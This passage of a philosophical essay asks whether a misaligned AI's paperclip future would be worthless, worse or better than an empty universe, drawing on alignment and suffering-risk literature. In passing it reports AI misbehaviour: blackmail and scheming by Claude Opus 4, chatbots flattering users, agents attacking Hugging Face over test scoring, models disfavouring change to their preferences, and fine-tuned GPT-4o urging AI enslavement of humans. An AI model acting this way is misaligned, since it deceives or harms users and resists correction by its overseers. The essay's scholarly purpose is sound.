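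After this exchange, the weighted count can still serve as a starting estimate, but a weak one. It depends on what is simple for a neural network after a particular course of training, which is much harder to know than the length of a computer program. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Even if they are right, an AI could have a goal that would leave the universe worthless and be open about it.

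### What happens on "most" reward functions

Some researchers have tried to prove results about most possible goals. The best known are theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which the philosopher David Thorstad examines closely. In a simplified version, an agent can either switch itself off or go on to one of 99 other final states, and it gives each of the 100 states a different reward. Across all the ways of assigning those rewards to the states, being switched off has the highest reward in only 1%, so in the other 99% the agent does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that choices which keep more options open tend to be at least as good on most reward functions. They conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

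Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, responds by replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. Once it enters, it can never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states, the highest reward falls there in 1,000 out of every 1,099 shuffles, or about 91%, so by the same reasoning as before, most agents would go to Dreamland. If they would, people have an easy way to make AIs harmless. But if a sensible agent would stay out because it sees that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is not good evidence of what an agent would do.

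Thorstad's other main objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards doesn't show how the agent could easily have turned out. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways to shuffle these numbers would make him prefer a crime, and adding more crimes to the list would raise that share. But however long the list is, he isn't lucky that he didn't become a criminal, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn about right and wrong made some rankings far more likely than others. He expects something similar of a well-trained superintelligence.

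Thorstad is writing about whether AIs would disempower humanity, but the objection applies equally to the value of the future they would create. Even if most goals lead to worthless futures, it doesn't follow that training will probably produce one of those goals. But the objection doesn't show that training will produce a good goal either. The comparison with upbringing supports that conclusion only if an AI comes to care about what it learns, and Bostrom's argument for orthogonality was that a machine could plan superbly without caring about morality at all.

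Thorstad also considers known cases in which systems learned the wrong goal. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value keys as well, and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. Another learned to chop trees so fast that it destroyed the forest when it moved to a new environment. Thorstad thinks none of these cases comes close to a catastrophic degree of error, and that many of them depend on very simple systems. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It answered no and explained why. This is good evidence that the model understood more than the literal instruction, but weaker evidence about its motives, because a model that didn't care about people could have learned to give the same answer.

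### Squirrels, sugar and sperm banks

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares make a case that doesn't require an AI's goals to be a random draw. They think that training gives an AI proxies, things that went along with good performance during training but no longer do so later. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the supplement, begins with the example of squirrels, which store nuts because they have an urge to, not because they have thought about winter. Their ancestors needed to survive the winter long before they could have understood such a plan, so natural selection gave them the simple urge. Humans similarly acquired a taste for sugar instead of a desire for nutrition. The taste worked well enough until people could make sweets, and now the foods that please it most are bad for them.

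Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to do the same, because it strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves an AI's score. They suggest this is why some chatbots flatter their users, even users at risk of psychosis. The training examples may also fail to distinguish helping people from getting them to say they have been helped.

Another entry in the supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, describes an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might have come to like moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colours, getting approving looks from its owner, or all of these and more. Any such mixture produces a red barn, but it may produce something completely different if the AI becomes much more intelligent and can change its surroundings.

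Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is human beings. Natural selection "trained" people to pass on their genes, but few people rushed to donate when sperm and egg banks opened. Yudkowsky and Soares ran an online poll in which a strange being offers, for one dollar, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million babies. Since people have 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. More than 1,500 people answered, and 51.1% accepted. Only 30% accepted at a price of $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the polls very seriously, partly because Yudkowsky's followers aren't typical people.

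This is a better argument than the count, because it describes a process that could produce strange goals. Like extremal Goodhart, it also explains why good behaviour in familiar conditions might not last. But it gives only limited support to the claim that the result would be neutral. An AI that took a preference for its owner's approving looks to extremes might produce minds, because those looks require an owner or something that resembles one. It would probably produce none if it preferred bright colours or smooth movements, which don't require anybody.

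In the example of evolution, natural selection selected only for the spread of genes, but its imperfect proxies turned into love, friendship and a sense of beauty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this and think people should celebrate it. In this case, a blind process produced creatures with goals other than the one it selected for, and the result was far from worthless. This is weak evidence that AIs' goals would also lead to something of value, since people judge their own proxies by standards that consist of those proxies. Still, it doesn't suggest that proxies usually lead to nothing of value.

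According to the supplement, the squirrel's urge had to come before any understanding of nutrition. Natural selection had no concept of nutrition in the squirrel's brain to work with. Language models, by contrast, first learn from a vast amount of text, so they have some concept of helping people before developers train them to be helpful. Training can then, at least in principle, tie a model's goals to that concept. Ambiguous examples are still a problem, because a model that knows about both help and praise could learn to seek either one.

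*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book, argues that the book's central thesis rests on an analogy with evolution instead of evidence, and that it offers no testable theory. Yudkowsky and Soares do point to some behaviour in existing systems. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, also from the supplement, argues that an AI that really wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both be helpful in ordinary conditions, so unusual cases are more informative. One of its examples is Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model that engaged in blackmail and scheming. The point about unusual cases is reasonable, but if blackmail counts as evidence of alien drives, then a model passing up a chance to blackmail someone should count as evidence against them.

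### What do language models prefer?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have anything like a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model preferred, repeating the questions and swapping the order of the options.

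The researchers assumed that each outcome x has an average utility μ(x), with some random variation σ²(x) around it. The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, for example, the model picks x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more its preferences resemble a single consistent ranking.

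The formula fitted larger models better. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Tossing a coin for every comparison would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, and the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest ones named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. These results count somewhat against the view that talk of an AI's goals is only a loose description of its behaviour, although the models departed from their rankings on many questions.

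A consistent ranking could still be random, because any fixed order of the 500 outcomes would contain no cycles. Comparing different models is more informative. If each model's utilities were drawn independently at random, with an average of zero, the similarity between two models' utilities (on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation) would usually be within about 0.09 of zero. Mazeika and colleagues found instead that the rankings became more alike as the models became more capable, even across different families of models, so the preferences don't look like independent random draws. They suggest that this is because the models learned from much of the same text.

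Some of the preferences were ugly. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. But larger models were generally more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. These are mostly opinions about things people write about, such as other people, countries and power, and their flaws are recognisable too.

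The way the models valued larger quantities matters for the paperclip argument as well. Arbital's paperclip maximiser gets as much from the billionth paperclip as from the first. Mazeika and colleagues often got a very good fit with

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

for N units of something, so that going from 10 to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Suppose that an AI with preferences of this shape gives 99% of its weight to squiggles and 1% to happy minds, and that both cost the same. It gets its highest score by giving the minds 1% of the galaxies. On a scale where the best future is worth 1,000,000 and value grows with the number of good lives, that future would be worth roughly 10,000. If the AI's utility grew in proportion to quantity, it would give every galaxy to squiggles. The researchers chose the logarithmic curve, though, and they tested stated choices about modest quantities, so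 nobody can conclude that a future AI would divide up the universe like this.

Training can also make a model's values worse without making them arbitrary. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and claimed among other things that AIs should enslave humans. The effect didn't appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The narrow training seems to have taught the model something like a bad character, of a kind common in human writing. A malicious goal requires victims, so it is unlikely to lead to a universe without minds.

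METR's investigation (August 2026) found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, seemed mainly concerned with how their test was scored. This concern looks more like one of Yudkowsky and Soares's proxies than like malice. An AI that took it to extremes might fill the galaxies with machines that record high scores, and on most views those machines would be worth no more than paperclips.

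### Would these preferences survive more intelligence?

Mazeika and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, which are well behind current systems. Testing newer models would not remove the main difficulty, which is that the researchers could ask only about outcomes they had thought of. A powerful AI would choose from everything physically possible, and its favourite outcome might be one nobody would think to list. Knowing how a person ranks 500 ordinary meals would help us a lot in predicting what they would order tonight, but much less in predicting what they would eat if they could design any substance and alter their own taste buds.

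An AI might also change its preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a model's present behaviour to a balance between many internal forces, and they expect a new balance when the model becomes more intelligent or takes more control over its surroundings. None of these experiments involved a system that had revised its own goals and gained the power to act on the result, so they can't rule out such a change.

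Mazeika and colleagues provide indirect evidence about whether an AI would try to keep the preferences it acquired in training. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked models to rank these futures alongside other outcomes. Larger models were less favourable to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean present models actively resist change. But Bostrom's argument about goal preservation predicts this result, and if the pattern continues, a powerful AI may try to keep much of what it acquired in training. It could still change its mind about what those preferences imply, as people do when they think hard about fairness or loyalty.

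If the preferences survive, their particular flaws will matter more than the number of goals an AI could have had. A future built on GPT-4o's unequal valuation of lives would be unjust, but it would presumably have people in it. It would therefore probably be either much better or much worse than one full of paperclips.

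## Could a misaligned future be worse than an empty universe?

A paperclip universe is worth zero only if nothing in it suffers. The factories might need workers, and if those workers felt pain and nothing good made up for it, the universe would be worth less than zero. A small share of the AI's resources would be enough. On a scale where an empty universe scores 0, the present world scores 1 and the best future scores 1,000,000, suppose that spending everything on miserable lives would score −1,000,000. An AI that spent one millionth of its resources on miserable minds and the rest on paperclips would then produce a universe that scores −1.

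Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. A future with that much suffering can still be better than an empty universe. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) describes one with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, a ratio of ten billion happy beings to each unhappy one. A paperclip universe has no such happy majority, so any suffering in it would bring its total value below zero.

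### Workers that feel pain

Tomasik writes about "suffering subroutines", smaller agents inside a larger system that might be suffering to some degree. A subroutine is normally a piece of a computer program that does one task, such as sorting a list, but he also uses the word for robots, cells and people. He thinks sentience has no sharp cut-off. In *What are suffering subroutines*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, he applies this view to subroutines because simple programs, like people, take in information, process it and act on the result. He is undecided about how much the simple subroutines matter.

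A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could have a practical reason to create pain. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. If pain were the most efficient way to stop mining robots from damaging themselves, an AI indifferent to suffering would use it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a similar example, in which trillions of artificial minds do computational labour under terrible conditions because this happens to be efficient.

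The workers might also have few pleasures. Sotala and Gloor draw on Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions produce specific reactions, such as fleeing in fear, while joy encourages play, which builds skills and friendships over time. An AI that planned everything centrally might benefit from workers that flee danger but gain little from workers that make friends.

This would make the universe worse than empty only if machines can suffer and the AI needs workers that can. If suffering requires a special kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger suggests, most robots may not have one. Pain must also work better than painless alternatives. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", which always feel good but feel even better when things go well. Tomasik says in Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*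 that he is still very confused about whether such minds are possible.

It is hard to tell from a program whether it suffers. In a learning task of fixed length, adding 10 to every reward can turn all the penalties into rewards without changing which behaviour is best, so a negative reward is poor evidence of pain. Tomasik gives the example of 20 programs that write to the same part of a disk, each erasing what the last one wrote. Nineteen of them end up frustrated if we interpret each as wanting its own pattern to stay there, but all succeed if we interpret each as wanting the disk to hold any pattern.

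### Simulated people

"Mind crime" is Bostrom's term for a wrong that an AI could commit inside its own computations. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he considered an AI that simulates humans in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to study their psychology, and then destroys them. Such an AI might simulate a city under attack ten thousand times to find out when people surrender. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI could simulate the evolution of life to estimate its chances of meeting other civilisations, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals.

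The AI would need to find detailed simulations more useful than rough models. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, refers to Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run through every step. Brains and ecosystems may be like this. But engineers can predict traffic jams quite well without modelling each driver in detail, and an AI may find that rough models of people are good enough too.

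A faithful simulation would also contain whatever happiness the original had, so simulating an ordinary town on an ordinary day might add value. The simulations would make the universe worse than an empty one only if the AI mostly studied bad lives or situations. A squiggle maker would have the most reason to study humans while they could still interfere with it, although it might have reason to study aliens for much longer.

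### Threats and spite

An AI might also create suffering to pressure another agent. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants people to be happy. The first could threaten to create billions of minds and torture them unless the second hands over some galaxies. There may be no torture if the threat works, but if it fails, the AI might carry it out so that others believe its next threat. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, says that AIs in conflict would have reason to avoid an outcome that is worse for all of them, but adds that the same is true of human wars, which rational opponents sometimes fail to avoid.

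Threats of this kind require at least two powerful agents, at least one of which cares about suffering. Two squiggle makers would gain nothing by torturing anyone, so they would threaten each other's squiggles instead. Bostrom's original story has only one AI, so it has no rival to threaten. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving AIs a simpler goal to fall back on if the main one fails, but they warn that if that goal were to reduce suffering, rival AIs could gain by causing suffering.

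DiGiovanni also considers AIs that want to cause harm for its own sake. Training might favour spite, as evolution sometimes has, or an AI might copy vengefulness from human writing. The model that learned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers, which shows that training can produce something like this by accident. A spiteful AI is very different from a paperclip maximiser because its goal requires victims.

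### An AI that is almost right

In a "near miss", an AI's goal is close to human values but has a flaw. Tomasik's essay on near misses, also published on Reducing Suffering, gives two main examples. In the first, SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect measure V of human values, but an error makes it maximise −V. Maximising −V means minimising V, so the AI uses all its skill to bring about the worst future it can. In the second, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills the galaxies with minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects the second future to contain far less suffering than the first, because the AI isn't aiming at suffering.

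Reversing the sign of a paperclip maximiser's goal does much less damage than reversing a goal based on a good measure of what people care about, because an AI needs such a measure to aim precisely at the opposite. The reversed maximiser would try to get rid of paperclips and might kill everyone who could make more. But the universe it left behind would still be worth about nothing, because neither version of its goal has anything to do with minds.

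This contradicts the common assumption that an AI becomes safer as its goal gets closer to human values. Tomasik thinks the risk of a near miss is about zero if nobody does any research on alignment (the work of giving AIs the goals their makers intend), rises as researchers make progress, and falls to zero again if they succeed completely. A simple model gives a curve of this shape. Suppose developers have to make an AI care about minds at all and then get the details right, and each step succeeds with probability p. A near miss happens when the first step succeeds and the second fails, so its probability is p(1 − p).

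| p | AI ignores minds | Near miss | Goal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 81% |

Progress from 0.1 to 0.5 nearly triples the risk of a near miss but makes success 25 times as likely. Whether that is better overall depends on how bad a typical near miss would be. Most near misses may be more like MisconfiguredMinds than SignFlip.

Sign errors do happen. DiGiovanni mentions a low-stakes case in which OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug trained it to produce them instead. Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example that he hopes is unrealistic, and notes that developers could guard against it with sanity checks or by having independent teams specify the goal. Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI a complete representation of human values, so that reversing its goal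 wouldn't make it pursue anything worse than death.

An AI could also have nearly all human values but give them the wrong weights. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought avoiding the "lascivious" dreams it might cause mattered more than avoiding the pain. Sotala and Gloor worry that an AI that learned its values from human history might give too much weight to such ideas. It could then create a civilisation that people would recognise as partly theirs but that contained an enormous amount of avoidable pain.

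Tomasik doesn't claim that near misses are worse overall than paperclip maximisers. An AI that almost shares human values might at least rule out torture, while a paperclip maximiser would have no objection to simulating people in unbearable pain if the results were useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience so badly that it creates hardly any sentient beings.

### How likely is any of this?

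Few writers give numerical probabilities for s-risks, and the verbal estimates differ. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. These views may be compatible, because Sotala and Gloor's definition of s-risks includes many futures that are far from the worst.

There are good reasons to expect an indifferent AI to cause little suffering. As DiGiovanni says, most possible goals are indifferent to suffering, so a failed attempt at alignment is unlikely to produce an AI that aims to increase it. Suffering, like happiness, also requires minds, and an efficient machine won't build minds it doesn't need. Sotala and Gloor discuss a related argument of West's, that people keep animals in factory farms out of laziness rather than cruelty. If growing meat from cells became cheaper than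 raising animals, the same desire for efficiency would end factory farming. An AI could likewise replace workers that feel pain with better machinery. Tomasik himself notes that paperclips just sit there once made, so they require much less computation than simulated lives.

Althaus and Gloor reply that only one of the many ways in which suffering could help an AI has to be real. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 2% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real would be about 18%. But they aren't independent, because several of them require that machines can suffer. If machines can't, none of those is real.

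They also admit that an AI might create happy subroutines by accident, but they expect accidental suffering to be more common because more arrangements of matter contain strong suffering than contain something people would value highly. Many people, they say, wouldn't care much about a Boltzmann brain that had a few seconds of intense happiness with no life or relationships around it, whereas a few seconds of agony seems bad even without a life story. This is a fair point about what people value, but the number of possible arrangements is weak evidence about what an AI would build.

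Tomasik has published figures comparing the amount of suffering under a typical rogue AI with the amount under an AI that humans inspire or control. The figures are in arbitrary units, and he calls them "made-up".

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Bizarre or extreme projects | −10 | |
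| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | | −3.2 |
| Unexpected ways to make the universe bigger | −100 | −70 |
| Unexpected ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The totals are within 10% of each other, which is too close to mean anything with numbers like these. Nearly half of the rogue AI's total comes from the possibility that it could enlarge the universe, which may be physically impossible. Without the two rows of unexpected discoveries, the totals are −110 for the rogue AI and −208.2 for the human-inspired AI, which then looks almost twice as bad. The figures also leave out happiness, and Tomasik treats near misses as a further consideration. The figures mainly show that someone as worried about suffering as Tomasik doesn't regard a paperclip maximiser as clearly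 worse than a human-inspired AI.

### Are pleasure and pain equally cheap?

If an AI or a civilisation set out to produce feelings as efficiently as possible, it might get much more pain than pleasure from the same energy. Carl Shulman considers this in Reflective Disequilibrium's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on his blog. He calls matter that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and matter that yields the most pain "dolorium". If H and D are the amounts of pleasure and pain that they produce per unit of energy, the net pleasure in the galaxy is roughly

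(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

Shulman assumes by default that hedonium produces as much pleasure per unit of energy as dolorium produces suffering (H = D). Under that assumption, if a civilisation spends 1% of its energy on hedonium and 0.1% on dolorium, the result is strongly positive. It would fall to zero only if dolorium were ten times as efficient as hedonium.

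Ordinary experience seems to suggest that pain is stronger than pleasure. In Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik writes that most of us wouldn't accept several minutes of torture for any emotional event of the same length. Shulman's explanation is that an animal loses all its future chances to reproduce when it dies but gains much less from mating once, so natural selection made a deadly injury feel worse than an orgasm feels good. The designer of hedonium wouldn't have to make pain stronger than pleasure, because hedonium doesn't have to keep an animal alive.

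In the comments, a reader, Gwern, objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating nerves easily produces pain but rarely pleasure. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to damage because damage is easy to detect in one place, and that artificial minds needn't have the same link. Knutsson (2017), in a reply to the post, accepts that future beings could feel more pleasure and more pain than humans can, but separately examines whether the two are equally efficient. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises a more basic objection, that there may be no pleasure to match the worst pain. On some Epicurean views, pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. If so, no technology could produce hedonium much better than perfect contentment.

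Even if Shulman is right, his argument is only partly reassuring about a paperclip universe. He sets evolution aside because nobody would be using the pain in dolorium to control behaviour. But an AI that gave its mining robots pain would be using it for that purpose, and might give them more pain than pleasure for reasons like evolution's. However, Shulman thinks that computers built for other tasks would matter far less than hedonium or dolorium. If he is right about this too, suffering workers might put a paperclip universe below zero but leave it much closer to zero than to either extreme.

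A reader of the post added that hedonium and dolorium would probably occur in the same futures, because a powerful group that wanted to make hedonium would be an obvious target for threats to make dolorium. There would be little of either if nobody powerful cared about them, which is roughly the situation in a universe with a single paperclip maximiser.

### When paperclips come out ahead

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Some supporters weigh suffering more heavily, and others hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On the second view, a universe of mindless paperclips is better than a flourishing civilisation of trillions in which one person is tortured, if we compare only what each future contains.

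For those who think happiness can outweigh suffering, the answer depends on how much happiness it takes. In Althaus and Gloor's example, there are 10 billion happy beings for every unhappy one. Someone who thinks one unhappy life outweighs 100 happy ones would still much prefer this future to paperclips, while someone who thinks it outweighs a trillion would prefer the paperclips.

Human-run futures could easily contain a lot of suffering even if they were mostly pleasant. Tomasik's largest entry for the human-inspired AI is for simulations that people would want for their own sake, such as violent games in which the monsters are conscious. Most of these simulations might be harmless, but there could be very many of them. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning AI with society's present values could lock in the faults of those values. For example, an AI that reflected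 present attitudes to farm animals might treat digital minds the same way.

Critics dispute giving suffering more weight than happiness. Classical utilitarians count 10²⁰ happy lives as being as good as 10²⁰ equally miserable lives are bad, so they would accept a great deal of suffering in exchange for even more happiness. Shulman suspects that people give extra weight to suffering partly because nobody has felt pleasures as intense as those of hedonium. He thinks someone who had felt both extremes would be less inclined to put suffering first. Nobody can check this yet, and people who have been tortured might reply that the critics don't know how bad extreme suffering is.

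It is also hard to build an acceptable theory on the idea that creating a happy person is neutral while creating a miserable one is bad. Sotala and Gloor, who are sympathetic to suffering-focused views, quote the philosopher Hilary Greaves on this difficulty. Some versions of the theory avoid it by treating a new life as neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated desires at all. On these versions, adding a person who has a long and wonderful life and one headache makes the universe worse, and every human-run future, however good, is worse than one of paperclips that feel nothing. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the theory.

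Ranking a paperclip universe above a human-run one also doesn't give anyone a reason to build a paperclip maximiser, which would kill everyone now alive and might create workers and simulations that suffer. Althaus and Gloor want people who share their concern to cooperate with those trying to prevent extinction, and to work on making vast suffering less likely if humanity survives.

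## Could a paperclip maximiser's universe be better than an empty one?

A paperclip universe would be worth more than nothing if someone in it had a good life, and the most obvious candidate is the AI itself. In *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, the LessWrong user DataPacRat described a scenario in which everyone dies whether or not the AI survives. DataPacRat asked anyone who would keep the AI whether they would still prefer it to a single bacterium, a population of trilobites, or australopithecines (small-brained relatives of early humans), looking for the point at which they valued the two about equally.

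One reader would keep the AI because paperclips are a human invention, so a universe full of them would be a sort of memorial to humanity. This reader would give up the AI for australopithecines but probably not for trilobites. The reader admitted that the preference might be confused, since nobody who cared about the memorial would be there to see it. Another reader would keep the AI because humans seem to value anything that brings order out of chaos, at least slightly. These are reasons for people to like the idea of such a universe, but they don't show that anything in it would go well for anyone.

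### Can making paperclips be a good life?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists say it is pleasant experience, and desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists say that things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement improve a life whether or not the person enjoys them. A participant in the thread suggested that a paperclip maximiser could do reasonably well on several of these theories, and also on perfectionism, which values excellence in science, technology and philosophy. The participant thought that, setting aside its effects on other life, the AI's existence was better than nothing but far short of the best use of the same resources.

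Desire theories seem the most favourable, because the AI wants one thing and gets an enormous amount of it. But another participant pointed out that the AI could turn the whole accessible universe into paperclips and still want to convert other parts of the multiverse. Suppose it makes 10⁴⁰ paperclips and wants another 10⁶⁰ that it can't make. Its life is worth 10⁴⁰ units if only satisfied desires count, but about −10⁶⁰ if each missing paperclip takes one unit away. The utility function in Arbital's definition has no maximum, so the AI will always want more paperclips than it has.

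Subtracting every unmet desire would also make most human lives count as bad. People want wars to end and dead friends to come back, but a life can go well without either. A desire theorist therefore has to limit which unmet desires count, and the AI's welfare could be hugely positive or hugely negative depending on the limit.

On an objective list theory, the AI would have plenty of knowledge but presumably no friendships. Whether it would have achievements depends on whether an achievement's goal must be worthwhile. If so, inventing a brilliant new way to make paperclips would not count. On a hedonist theory, the answer depends entirely on whether the most efficient design for a paperclip maker happens to feel pleasure, pain or nothing.

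Some people wouldn't count the AI's satisfaction even if it were real. One participant judged its life not worth living, and found an AI obsessed with paperclips about as repugnant as a cow that wants to be eaten. Another joked in reply about liking chocolate ice cream and therefore refusing to buy friends vanilla or strawberry. The first participant said a friend who asks for cocaine would be a better comparison. But cocaine is a bad present largely because it damages other things the friend cares about, such as health and work. A paperclip maximiser doesn't care about anything else, so the ice cream seems the closer comparison for someone who takes the cosmopolitan standpoint seriously.

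All of this matters only if the AI can have a good or bad life. One participant tended to think of paperclip maximisers as conscious, but only because using bits of one's own brain made them easier to imagine. That reason is probably common, but it isn't evidence that the AI is conscious. If Sidgwick was right that nothing is good apart from consciousness, an AI that isn't conscious doesn't benefit from getting what it wants.

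The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini deny that a being has to be conscious to have well-being. They argue that many theories of mind, combined with the leading theories of well-being, imply that some existing AI systems already have well-being. If they are right, a paperclip maximiser is a strong candidate for it, because its desire is so clear. But unmet desires then become a more serious problem, because a universe of machines that feel nothing could be worse than an empty one if their desires went unmet.

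One good life also has very little value on the scale of a universe. If the present world, with about 10¹⁰ people, has a value of 1, one life as good as the average human life has a value of about 10⁻¹⁰. A paperclip universe could be much better than an empty one only if the AI's welfare grew with the AI's size, or if the universe contained very many minds.

### A society that runs on paperclips

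Arun thinks that a paperclip maximiser's universe would contain many minds. Getting enough steel would require better mining, missions to other planets and enough energy to power them. The machines might wonder whether there is accessible iron beyond the solar system, or whether they could make iron economically by fusing lighter elements. If they all ran the same software, they might cooperate almost perfectly. But the system might keep agents with different software so that it could try competing approaches and preserve the ones that worked. Arun suggests that lasting partnerships and communities could follow, with something that works like love, friendship, tribalism or hatred. There might even be play and art, if creative thought needs them.

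He compares this to evolution, which selected only for replication and still led to friendship and music. But evolution couldn't plan. It produced animals by making small changes to earlier ones and keeping whatever worked, whereas a superintelligence could design each machine from scratch and leave out anything that didn't help.

Arun accepts that the outcome depends on whether a central authority keeps enforcing the goal. Without one, a machine that used slightly more energy to copy itself and less to make paperclips would leave more descendants. After enough generations, making paperclips might be a leftover habit or have stopped altogether. With a central authority, the machines would be more like the cells of one body, but some would still go rogue, as cancer cells do. The authority would tolerate rogue machines if removing them took more resources than ignoring them, and a small ecosystem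 of these machines might grow up around it.

Participants in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* had already argued about whether an AI's goal could drift like this. One thought it would, because mutations would build up over billions of years. Another answered that properly stored digital data doesn't mutate the way genes do, because a machine can keep backups and check them.

A simple calculation supports the second participant. Suppose a machine stores its goal as 8,000 bits, keeps 11 copies, and once a second corrects each bit to whatever most of the copies say. Suppose also that each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, independently of the others. An error survives only if at least six copies flip together, which has a probability of about

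462 × (10⁻⁶)⁶ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻³⁴

where 462 is the number of ways to choose six copies out of 11. Over ten billion years, one machine would expect about 10⁻¹² errors. With a machine at each of the 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's supercluster, there would be about 12 errors in total. With 21 copies instead of 11, the expected total falls to about 10⁻²⁶.

Random errors are therefore unlikely to change the goal, and bad decisions are a more plausible cause. Light takes years to travel between stars, so a central authority would have to let distant machines make many of their own choices, and it might accept less reliability in exchange for faster production. One participant suggested that an AI might put off research into protecting its data because making paperclips seemed more urgent. Another replied that nobody can build advanced computers without error correction, and that even ordinary hard drives set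 aside a good deal of space for it. If the goal did drift, the result would not necessarily be good. Arun compares rogue machines to cancers and viruses.

### Would curiosity disappear?

In one of Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future, a mind without boredom replays a single experience for ever. Some critics object that curiosity and a taste for variety are not accidents of human nature. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to look for new information, because what it learns now may help it later. Fruit flies search with many short moves and an occasional long one, which can be an efficient way to find things in unknown locations. On this view, a superintelligence would have a better version of boredom than a fruit fly because it would be better at searching.

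How much curiosity would it need? Suppose an AI has T units of resources and can test paperclip factory designs at a cost of one unit each. The quality of each design is a random number between 0 and 1, so the best of n designs has an average quality of n/(n + 1). After n tests, the AI puts everything it has left into the best design, and its expected output is

(T − n) × n/(n + 1)

This is highest when n is √(T + 1) − 1, or roughly the square root of T.

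| Resources | Best number of tests | Share spent on testing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 0.1% |
| 10²⁰ | about 10¹⁰ | one ten-billionth |

As the AI gains resources, it explores more but uses a smaller share of them to explore, so both sides can be partly right. The curiosity in such a universe might be almost nothing compared with the best attainable future. But a ten-billionth of the resources that Bostrom thought could support 10³⁸ simulated people would still support 10²⁸. One critic thinks a paperclip maximiser would probably produce more of what humans value than all of history so far, though much less than an AI that aimed to produce it.

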